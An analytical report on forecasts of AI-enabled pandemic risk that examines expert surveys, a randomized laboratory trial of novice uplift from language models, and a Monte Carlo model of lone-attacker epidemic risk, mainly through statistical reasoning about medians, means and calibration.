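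The same thing can distort the "fivefold" increase. Dividing one median by the other gives 5, but the condition multiplies expert A's risk by 1.3, expert B's by 1.5 and expert C's by 10.5. The median increase is therefore 1.5-fold, and no expert's increase is close to fivefold.

The typical expert in the real survey may well have forecast a roughly fivefold increase. Checking this would require dividing each expert's conditional forecast by their own baseline and taking the median of those ratios. The Forecasting Research Institute did a similar calculation in its 2026 survey on catastrophes that kill over 10% of humanity, working out the share of total risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median expert's share was 67% if AI progressed rapidly. Dividing the median probability for AI catastrophes (10%) by the median for all catastrophes (15%) also gives 67%, so dividing the medians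 sometimes works as a shortcut.

### A forecast that was at least five years out

By April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, OpenAI's o3 model could match the top virologists. The institute thinks AI had probably met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. The experts had expected most of the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The superforecasters also underestimated the pace of AI progress, as had participants in the 2022 tournament.

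The participants were at a disadvantage because nobody had yet measured the score that AI had to match. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged the comparison with teams of virologists after it had seen the survey results. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant for the comparison in March 2025. Participants may have overestimated how well a top team would do. According to TIME, they also didn't know that SecureBio's Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study, was already testing AI systems for this ability. Some of their error may therefore have come from misjudging how good AI already was, rather than how fast it would improve.

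An expert who is wrong about AI progress can still be right about what it would mean for biology, which is a good reason to ask for conditional forecasts. The 1.5% forecast doesn't depend on when participants expected AI to reach the score. The 0.3% forecast does, because it averages over futures with and without the AI advance, and participants had given too much weight to the futures without it.

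### Is the risk now 1.5%?

In July 2025 TIME reported the study under a headline saying today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. TIME reasoned that AI could now do what the forecasters had said would raise the risk fivefold. The article also warned that very rare events are hard to forecast and that the forecasters had misjudged AI progress.

There is a real argument for 1.5%. If someone gives a 1.5% risk on a condition, then learns that the condition holds and learns nothing else relevant, that person's new estimate should be 1.5%. To stay at 0.3%, they would need a reason to change the conditional forecast. AI also met the condition about a year earlier than the scenario assumed, which leaves more time before 2028 for the skill to improve and spread. Nor was o3 a fluke. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, from the winter of 2025–26, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic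 outperform human experts on the virology test. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that also works on biological threats.)

The counterargument is that "nothing else relevant" does not hold, because the experts have since learned which AI system reached the score and what else it could and couldn't do. Suppose an expert thought that an AI with such a score was equally likely to be useful in a laboratory, with an annual risk of 2.8%, or good only at answering questions, with an annual risk of 0.2%. The expert's overall estimate would be the average, 1.5%. If later evidence persuades the expert that the AI is 90% likely to be good only at answering questions, the estimate falls to 0.46%, even though the original estimate was not a mistake.

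Some researchers already doubted that such skills mattered much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review published in the month the survey began, concluded that access to information through the public models of the time did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack compared with access to the internet alone. It noted that an attacker needs more than information, and that researchers had no detailed account of how information leads to real harm. The review predates o3, so it can't settle how dangerous o3 is, but causing an epidemic still takes more than getting questions answered.

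Safeguards also complicate the comparison. By the time of TIME's article, Anthropic had activated extra protections against biological misuse for a new Claude model, but the law still didn't require DNA companies to screen orders. Conditions therefore didn't match the scenario that brought the median down to 0.4%. The published summary doesn't include the safeguards the experts assumed when they answered 1.5%, so conditions may not have matched those assumptions either.

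The later survey by Parry and colleagues is the best evidence of what experts now believe. After o3 had met the condition, they again got a median of 0.3%. They asked a different mix of people, and some may not have known about o3's result, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. TIME reported that the institute planned to ask the original experts again, which would be a more direct check.

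The 1.5% figure is the median expert's estimate, made in early 2025, of the risk in 2028 if AI had met the condition. Calling it the current expert estimate therefore goes too far. Most attacks of this kind would take time to prepare, so an expert who gave 1.5% for 2028 could have given a lower figure for 2025.

The surprise should also change how much weight a reader gives each expert. In the invented group of three, the simple average of the conditional forecasts is 1.33%. But experts A and B gave AI a 60% and a 50% chance of reaching the score, while expert C gave it only 5%. A reader who trusted all three equally beforehand should now weight them in proportion to those probabilities, 60 to 50 to 5. This lowers the average to 0.95%, because expert C had the highest conditional forecast and loses most of their weight. In the real survey, the adjustment could raise or lower the average,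 depending on whether the experts who expected fast AI progress were also more worried about epidemics.

### Three ways to combine five answers

TIME attributed both figures to the "average" respondent, though they are medians. The mean and the geometric mean are other ways to combine experts' answers. Suppose five experts answer 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The table shows the result of each method and how it changes when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

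| Method | Result | If the top answer is 50% instead of 5% | If the bottom answer is 0.00005% instead of 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 1.27% | 10.3% | 1.27% |
| Geometric mean | 0.21% | 0.33% | 0.08% |

The mean is six times the geometric mean, so in this group the choice between them changes the estimate more than the AI condition did in the survey, where the median rose fivefold.

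The median describes the group's opinion well and protects against typing errors and people who misunderstood the scale. But using it means treating the size of every answer except the middle one as uninformative, so if the expert who said 5% knows about a real plot, the median won't reflect that knowledge.

The mean suits a reader who finds all five equally credible, and it is also the natural choice for calculating expected deaths. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, expected deaths are 1,270 a year using the mean, 300 using the median and about 210 using the geometric mean. But the mean is badly inflated if the person who said 5% would have given a much lower number when asked for odds, as many members of the public did in the institute's earlier survey.

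The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five answers. It averages their orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too low cancels one ten times too high. That makes sense if experts' errors are multiplicative and equally likely in both directions. However, a single answer of zero makes the mean zero, and several people in the 2022 tournament gave zero for extinction.

The geometric mean also produces probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For the five experts, it gives 0.21% for an epidemic and 98.7% for no epidemic. Forecasters usually avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and converting the result back to a probability. Here that also gives 0.21% for an epidemic, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small.

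Forecasts of common diseases offer some evidence that combining answers helps. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports well-calibrated forecasts from a panel whose answers were combined using a form of the mean that weights every expert equally. In *Short-term leprosy forecasting from an expert opinion survey*, individual experts varied widely, gave narrow ranges and occasionally did badly, but the group forecast about as well as statistical methods. Researchers could check these forecasts against new case counts for both diseases. They can't check in the same way whether 0.21% or 1.27% is the better estimate for an event that may not happen for a century.

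A careful report would give all three figures, so that readers can use whichever fits their purpose.

### What the interval around the median measures

The institute's chart of the experts' forecasts shows a 95% confidence interval for each median. If researchers repeatedly drew 46 experts at random from the same population and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the median answer of the whole population. The interval is not a range in which the true risk probably lies.

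One simple way to calculate such an interval is to sort the 46 answers and take the 17th and 30th as its ends. How extreme the 16 lowest and 16 highest answers are doesn't affect the interval. For example, it would stay the same if the 16 experts with the highest estimates all raised them to 50%.

Surveying more experts would narrow the interval. If 4,600 experts held the same mix of views, it would run from about the 2,234th answer to the 2,367th, which is the middle 3% of the answers. The institute would then know almost exactly what the median expert believed. But a larger survey would not add to what the experts know about epidemics, and the interval would be just as narrow if they were all wrong in the same direction.

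The spread of individual answers is a better sign of how much experts disagree than the interval around the median. The institute's summary of the 2025 study gives only medians and their intervals, but individual answers in the later survey by Parry and colleagues were very far apart. The spread measures only disagreement between experts, each of whom may also be very unsure of their own answer.

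Righetti estimates the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%, a 70-fold spread. The range describes uncertainty about the risk itself, so surveying more people wouldn't necessarily narrow it.

The institute's intervals can also mislead when used to compare the baseline with the conditional forecasts. The same people gave both, so the intervals could overlap even if every expert thought the AI advance would raise the risk. A better test of whether the increase is real is how many people raised their own estimate, and by how much.

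The interval also doesn't account for experts who declined to take part. According to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, the institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 3% completed the survey. The institute had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. The post concludes that the results shouldn't change anyone's views much.

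That is a serious weakness, since people who already worry about engineered epidemics might be more willing to give up a day or two. But a survey this long would put off busy people whatever their views, and nobody knows how those who declined would have answered. The institute could partly check this by asking a random sample of them only the baseline question, which takes a few minutes. If their median were 0.03%, it would be well outside the range most readers would infer from the original interval.

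## A laboratory trial that put the forecasters to the test

Researchers can't yet check a forecast of 0.3% for 2028, but they can test one belief behind it, that language models help untrained people do laboratory biology. Uplift is how much access to an AI system raises a person's success at a task, compared with other tools. In the summer of 2025 a nonprofit called Active Site ran the largest public trial of uplift in a laboratory, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result before anyone knew it.

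### Five successes against four

Active Site recruited 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models. The other 77 had the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety filters switched off. One of these models, o3, had matched the top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test a few months earlier. The scientists who assessed the work didn't know who had used AI.

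The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 with language models (5.2%).

This doesn't show that the models were useless, because nine successes in total are too few to tell. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, points out that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result.

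The team had planned for far more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues afterwards combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI access made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true figure was above 1. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. AI access most likely gave a modest benefit, and a fivefold benefit looks very unlikely.

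Completing the core tasks is also a long way from making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate exercises and chose a virus that can't replicate by itself. But participants had only four hours of training in using language models, so a determined person with more practice might have got more help from them.

### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel consisted of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Parry and colleagues report the median prediction for the share of each trial group that would complete the core tasks.

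| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Both groups of experts together | 20% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The panel's forecast for the internet group wasn't bad. If the true success rate had been the forecast 12%, a group of 76 would still have produced five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. The forecast for the AI group was much worse. If the true rate had been the forecast 27%, four or fewer successes out of 77 would happen about once in a million trials, and even at the superforecasters' 16%, about once in 280. The trial was too small to measure the uplift precisely, but it clearly showed that most forecasters had expected too much.

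Every group's forecasts were too high, so the group with the lowest forecasts was the most accurate. Superforecasters ranked first, biosecurity experts second and virologists last, but the statistical support for this order is weak. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got p-values of 0.065 for the AI group and 0.179 for the internet group. Comparing the superforecasters with all the experts gave 0.239 and 0.727. None of these reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. When they resampled the respondents many times, the order held in more than 75% of the resamples. They call the order robust, which seems too strong if it could fail almost a quarter of the time.

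The virologists' last place has somewhat better support. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the most accurate fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy had nothing to do with profession, the chance of finding no virologist among the top 15 would be about 1.5%. (The choice of a fifth was arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues admit.)

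Virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, but their forecasts look better as estimates of how much AI would help. Their medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Dividing one median by another can mislead, as it could in the earlier survey, but the virologists' overestimates of novices aren't a good reason to dismiss their forecasts of uplift.

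The superforecasters may also have done well because they generally expect little to happen. In the 2022 tournament, they gave even lower probabilities than the experts did to AI results that later occurred. In Active Site's laboratory trial, a low guess happened to be right, and a single trial is not enough to distinguish skill from a habit of guessing low.

### What the result did to the 0.3%

Before the results came in, the panel had also estimated the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the 77 panelists answered again, knowing how the trial had ended. Twenty-six lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

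The shift is small but probably real. If the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split as lopsided as 26 to 9 would happen less than 1% of the time. They lowered their forecasts much more for whether novices could make a virus than for an outbreak.

Some answers about a hypothetical trial help explain the difference. Parry and colleagues asked what the outbreak risk would be if Active Site repeated the experiment in 2026 with newer models and got particular results.

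| Share of the AI group that completes the core tasks | Median outbreak risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The middle row assumes that only 5% of the internet group succeed, so it describes a fivefold uplift. The forecasters thought this would roughly double the risk. Between the first two rows, each extra percentage point of success in the laboratory adds 0.02 percentage points of risk. Extending that line down to a success rate of zero leaves a risk of 0.2%. This rough calculation from group medians suggests that about two-thirds of the 0.3% came from sources other than novices using AI, which is plausible because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by governments or trained scientists. If so, a low success rate among novices could remove only a minor part of the total risk.

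The last row, which assumes that half of novices succeed, is close to another panel's estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey. The median expert in that survey gave a risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The scenarios differ, though, because the virus in the trial is simpler to make than influenza.

The trial casts more doubt on the earlier survey's 1.5%, which assumed only that AI had matched top virologists on a written test. The novices had a model that met this condition, and they gained little from it. Forecasters who gave 1.5% mainly because they expected a high test score to mean practical help for beginners now have good reason to lower their estimate. Those who were thinking of trained biologists, or of the better models that would exist by 2028, have much less reason to change theirs.

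Both surveys began with a median of 0.3% for the same year, but the match is only limited evidence for the figure because the panels and questions differed. The earlier median came from experts alone, while superforecasters made up almost two-fifths of the later panel. The later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, even if they killed fewer than 100,000 people. Because this wider definition makes the event more likely, panels with identical beliefs should have given a higher figure the second time, though the difference may be too small to notice among answers that vary 200-fold. Some of the later respondents may also have seen the earlier 0.3% in the press.

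### Weighting experts by their record

The 77 forecasters counted equally towards these medians, however well they did on the trial. An established alternative, Cooke's classical model, gives more weight to people who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. The risk analyst Roger Cooke set it out in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, and it is called "classical" because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* cites work that applied structured expert judgement to volcanic eruptions and foodborne disease.

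Experts first answer calibration questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time over many questions.

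The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits that pattern. Suppose there are N questions, that sᵢ is the share of true answers that landed in bin i, and that pᵢ is the share that should have. The organisers calculate

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

which is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. (An empty bin contributes nothing to the sum.) They then look up the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by bad luck, using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the score.

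An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model includes a second score for informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with the whole span of the panel's answers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and organisers usually give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

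Here are three invented experts who have each answered 12 questions. The middle columns count the true answers that fell in each bin.

| Expert | Lowest 5% | Next 45% | Next 45% | Highest 5% | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.0 | 87% |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.5 | 13% |
| C | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 | 2.0 | 0.05% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but the true values fell outside them so often that C gets almost no weight in the model. If A, B and C put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, their simple average is 0.8% and the weighted average is 0.13%.

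The 12 questions that Parry and colleagues scored could serve as calibration questions because they had definite answers, respondents had given ranges for them, and a dozen is about the usual number for such studies. Parry and colleagues used a simpler method with a similar aim, analyzing the 15 most accurate people separately. This group's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before the results and 0.10% after, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for everyone. Its members still disagreed widely, with quartiles of 0.01% and 0.725% before the results, so selecting the most accurate forecasters did little to reduce the uncertainty.

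All 12 questions concern one trial, so if novices are clumsier than expected, most of the answers will be low together. But the formula treats the questions as 12 separate tests, so it might have penalized expert C many times for a single mistake about novices. Someone who was pessimistic about novices for a poor reason would look well calibrated. Questions from a dozen unrelated experiments would be much better.

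Even a fair set of laboratory questions would cover only some of the factors that determine the risk of an attack. A forecaster also has to judge how many people want to cause an epidemic, whether they would choose biology, and whether the authorities would stop them. An expert on terrorism might know a great deal about these questions without knowing how quickly undergraduates learn laboratory skills. Outbreak forecasts also involve much smaller probabilities. Estimating that 12% of novices will succeed is an ordinary forecast, but forecasting an outbreak requires choosing between 0.005% and 1%, and people have little practice and no feedback with probabilities that small.

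*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* also cites a 2017 paper by Abigail Colson and Cooke that tests the model by using some of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score the weighted panel. Performance weights generally did better than equal weights. But both sets of questions came from the same studies, so this is good evidence that skill carries over to similar questions and little evidence that it carries over to forecasting attacks.

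It therefore seems sensible to report the weighted figure for an outbreak forecast alongside the unweighted one rather than in place of it. In this survey, the medians for the most accurate fifth and for all respondents differ by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the disagreement within either group.

### Whether agreement after feedback is knowledge

The outbreak forecasts varied notably less in the second round than in the first. Parry and colleagues see this as a growing consensus, but between the rounds respondents learned both the trial's results and what the others had forecast, and either could have narrowed the range.

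The range of forecasts would narrow somewhat even if everyone learned the same thing from the trial and ignored one another. If each person cut their forecast by a third, the quartiles would go from 0.005% and 1% to about 0.0033% and 0.67%. The gap in percentage points would be a third smaller, but the upper quartile would still be 200 times the lower one. That ratio shrinks only if people with high forecasts cut them by a larger proportion than people with low forecasts do.

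The forecasters' estimates may have moved closer together because the forecasters learned something from the trial. Someone who estimated 1% was perhaps counting on language models to create many new attackers, a belief the trial undermines. A forecaster at 0.005% probably never believed this and so had nothing to revise.

Conformity would also lead people with low forecasts to raise them towards the middle, even though the trial's results were a reason to lower them. Nine people did raise their forecasts. They may have been copying the group or reacting to AI progress in the three months between the surveys. Moving towards the group can be reasonable, since the other forecasts may contain information a forecaster lacks. But it makes the 65 forecasts less independent, so their agreement should add less to a reader's confidence than agreement among 65 independent forecasts would.

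In the 2022 tournament, participants saw one another's forecasts and argued for four months, but the gap between superforecasters and experts on extinction barely closed. This suggests that the trial's results, and not just seeing other people's forecasts, produced at least part of the agreement here, although the participants and questions were different.

The institute could find out what caused the agreement in a later survey by showing a random half of the panel only the results of a trial and the other half only the group's forecasts. That would still not show whether the agreed figure was right.

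### Trials with newer models

The panel also predicted what would happen if Active Site repeated its trial. The median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The quartiles for 2026 were 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range that shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how confident they were. In a group of 77, a success rate within that range requires exactly five successes, which would happen about 18% of the time if the true rate were exactly 7%.

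It is hard to run such trials fast enough to keep up with new models. A researcher who worked on the 2025 trial, writing for METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says four new leading models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The researcher proposes running trials about twice a year and using the results to check quicker tests.

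Tests on a computer are faster than laboratory trials but can produce very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The models dated from mid-2025, as did those that gave novices little or no advantage in the laboratory.

A reanalysis of Active Site's records suggests that bad advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, kept participants from succeeding. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) studied one core task in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom 12 (21%) went on to succeed. Participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination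 that could work. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, so the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

Sixty people in the AI group requested materials for the task. If good advice had led all 60 to choose correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. If completions of all three core tasks had risen in the same proportion, the AI group's success rate would have been nearly 11%, which the median forecaster didn't expect until 2030. On the forecasters' curve, that rate corresponds to an outbreak risk of about 0.4%. This is a rough upper estimate. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

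Other 2026 studies tested people's plans. In one, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with a little scientific training wrote plans for hypothetical attacks, with or without an AI model that Amazon was evaluating before release. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. This result gives some support to forecasting each kind of weapon separately, as Lugar did, but a better plan may still fail in practice.

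The AI developer Reflection ran a smaller planning exercise for its Beam model. It compared novices using Beam with novices using another company's model, Kimi K3, so it measured what Beam would add when Kimi K3 was already available. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the difference was not statistically significant.

Amazon and Reflection used the two planning studies to help decide how to release their own models. Neither study was designed to revise an outbreak forecast. The panel's 0.2% predates both studies and the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, so it reflects only the 2025 trial. The reanalysis is a reason to expect more uplift from current models than the panel did, but it is based on old transcripts and tests of AI advice, with no new novices in a laboratory.

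Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. A trial that copied Active Site's design could test the 7% forecast, but it would need many more people to test it well. In a group of 77, a true rate of 7% produces about five successes on average and a rate of 11% produces eight or nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

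## The GovAI model of a lone attacker

A laboratory trial measures how many people can complete a task. Turning that result into an annual risk of an epidemic also requires estimates of how many people might attempt an attack and what would happen if they did. Righetti built a model that does this at GovAI in 2025 and put the risk at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

The model covers only attacks by a single person or a group of up to five, acting without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if the disease is transmissible and kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

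### Three groups of people and six numbers

Righetti divides potential attackers into people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (called "graduates" below), and everyone else. The model has six inputs:

- the number of people who could afford to try
- the share of them who could succeed technically
- the share of those who would get past practical obstacles, such as the police
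- the share who would make a serious attempt in a given year, meaning at least a month of effort
- the chance that an attack escalates into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

The first input has the best data behind it. American universities award about 2,600 relevant PhDs a year. Adding graduates from earlier years and the rest of the world, and subtracting people who couldn't afford the equipment, gives roughly 100,000 people. Righetti raised this to 150,000 after checking private sources.

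The sources disagreed on the chance of technical success. A 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues put it at 55% to 75% for highly skilled individuals, while the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey implied about 11% for PhDs. Righetti chose 20%. The survey figure depends on how long attackers would persevere. Righetti estimated this partly from past terrorist plots, assuming that about half of those still trying give up each time the duration of the effort doubles. As a rough check, Righetti looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

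The obstacle figures come mostly from comparison classes. Of 32 known plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War, two injured the target. Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded. Of 82 individuals recorded as seeking a CBRN weapon, 21 obtained one. None of these classes is much like the modeled attack, and Righetti treats the first two only as lower and upper bounds.

The 20% chance of escalation is based largely on private conversations with experts. Righetti gave the survey little weight here because its answers split into two opposed camps. He left out some of the reasoning because it could help an attacker. The death toll estimate is based on the history of natural epidemics. Righetti used his own judgement to set the final value for all six inputs.

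### Multiplying steps and adding branches

Each group is a branch, so the model multiplies the inputs within each group and adds the three results. Adding is accurate enough because two attacks in the same year would be extremely rare.

| | Biology PhDs | Graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed technically | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
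| Could also get past the obstacles | 22,000 | 100,000 | 49,000 |
| Serious attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Annual chance of an attack | 0.66% | 0.30% | 0.05% |

The chances in the last row add up to about 1% a year. With a 20% chance of escalation, the risk of an epidemic is about 0.2% a year. PhDs account for almost two-thirds of that risk, although graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1.

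In Righetti's summary table, the label on the obstacle figures is evidently the wrong way round. It describes them as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", 67% for PhDs and 33% for the other two groups, which would make PhDs the easiest to stop. The text defines the input as a success rate, and the arithmetic treats it as one, since 67% of the 33,000 PhDs who could succeed technically is 22,000.

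The values also vary. For graduates, the value is 33% in the summary, 26% in the detailed tables, and 50% in the text. Dividing the 100,000 capable graduates by the 250,000 who pass the technical step gives 40%. The first two could be the mean and the median of the same range, 10% to 70%, but the others have no obvious explanation.

None of this changes the total much. Using 26% for both non-PhD groups gives an annual risk of 0.18%, and using 50% gives 0.22%. Taking the label literally also gives 0.18%, though graduates would then replace PhDs as the largest source of risk.

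### Why the simulation gives 0.15%

Righetti's headline figure is the median of 100,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run randomly draws a value for every input from its range of uncertainty, then multiplies and adds these values to get a result. The 90% interval is the range that remains after dropping the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results.

A calculation by hand may not match that median. The counts of capable people in the table above seem to be means, because they add up to 171,000, while the simulation's median for all three groups together is 89,000. The rates of trying look more like medians, so multiplying the counts by the rates gives neither a mean nor a median.

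Using medians throughout doesn't solve the problem, because adding the medians of each group doesn't give the median of the total. Righetti's simulated medians for an attack are 0.35% for PhDs, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. They add up to 0.5%, but the median for all three together is 1%. In many runs at least one group's value is unusually high, which raises the total.

A 1% chance of attack and a 0.15% chance of an epidemic imply an escalation rate of 15% instead of 20%. Rounding may explain the difference, since the 20% comes from three guesses whose product is 16%.

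The difference between the median and the mean matters more than the difference between 0.15% and 0.2%, which is trivial beside a 70-fold range. Most of the inputs have skewed distributions, in which a value can be ten times too low or ten times too high, but the high errors raise the average far more than the low ones reduce it. In one of Righetti's side calculations, the number of Americans a year who would attempt such an attack because of extremist beliefs has a median of 0.1 and a mean of 0.46.

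For many inputs, Righetti uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. If its 90% range runs from the median divided by k to the median multiplied by k, then

mean = median × e^(s²/2), where s = ln(k)/1.645

The rate of trying among PhDs has a median of 0.3 per million and ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million, so k is 10, s is 1.4 and the mean is 0.8 per million.

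A lognormal distribution that fits the published result, 0.15% with a range from 0.02% to 1.4%, has a mean of about 0.35%. Working upwards from the ranges of the separate inputs gives about 0.6%. Someone who is unsure of the annual risk should use its mean as the probability for next year, just as an expert torn equally between 3% and zero should say 1.5%. On Righetti's own assumptions, then, the chance of such an epidemic next year is two to four times the headline figure. (The mean is also the less stable of the two, because it depends on how plausible the highest values are.)

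### The guess that matters most

The next table shows how much the range for an attack by a PhD would shrink if researchers learned the exact value of one input. The calculation assumes that Righetti's published ranges are lognormal and independent.

| Input with a known value | 90% range for an attack by a PhD, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02% to 6.6% |
| Getting past obstacles | 0.02% to 6.4% |
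| Number of people | 0.03% to 5.2% |
| Technical success | 0.03% to 5.2% |
| Rate of trying | 0.07% to 2.1% |

Knowing exactly how often people attempt an attack would narrow the model's range of estimates from about 300-fold to 30-fold, while knowing any other single input exactly would leave the range above 180-fold.

The published evidence for this rate is weak and partly contradictory. At 0.03 per million a year, 20 million graduates would make 18 serious attempts in 30 years, but Righetti counts only about two known cases in which a graduate might have pursued an epidemic weapon. Some attempts surely never become public, and experts told Righetti that the true number of Americans who set out to use ricin could be more than 30 times the official count. It is therefore possible that there were nine times as many attempts as known cases, as the rate implies, but nobody can check this.

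One of the comparisons also seems to contain a mistake. The appendix puts the rate of plots against US presidents at one per 400 million adults a year. The main text gives it as 32 per 400 million, which is 32 times as high, and uses that figure as a benchmark. The appendix's final best guess is one serious attempt per billion people a year, a thirtieth of the main text's rate for graduates. Lowering the rates for all three groups by a factor of 30 would lower the risk of an epidemic by the same factor.

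By contrast, the survey respondents' typical answer implied that one in 100,000 PhDs, or 10 per million, would make a serious attempt in 2026. Righetti found some of the survey's answers unreasonably high and used them only as an upper bound.

### When the guesses are wrong together

The simulation's range also depends on whether the inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the work is harder than experts think, it is probably harder for all three groups. If many plots have stayed secret, the estimated rate of attempts is probably too low for all three. Independent draws don't account for this, because a high value for one group often coincides with a low value for another and the errors partly cancel.

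In Righetti's figures, the simulated chance of an attack from the three groups combined has a median of 1% and a range from 0.1% to 8%. If the groups' risks always rose and fell together, each percentile of the total would be the sum of the groups' percentiles. The median would then fall to 0.5% and the range would run from about 0.02% to 9%, so the top would be several hundred times the bottom instead of 80 times. The true values lie somewhere between these two cases. The mean would be the same in both, because the mean of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts move together.

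A shared cause also changes the mean when inputs are multiplied. People who expect to succeed are more likely to try, so technical success and the rate of trying may be high together. If the two always rose and fell together for PhDs, the range for an attack would widen to between 0.01% and 15%, and the mean would rise from 1.7% to 4.6%.

The attackers introduce another kind of dependence. Anyone who manages the technical work is probably unusually capable or determined, and so more likely to get past the other obstacles. To keep the model simple, Righetti allowed for this by raising the chances of getting past those obstacles by hand instead of adding a correlation. One reviewer complained that the two steps were too closely linked to estimate separately.

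### Deaths and the weight of the worst cases

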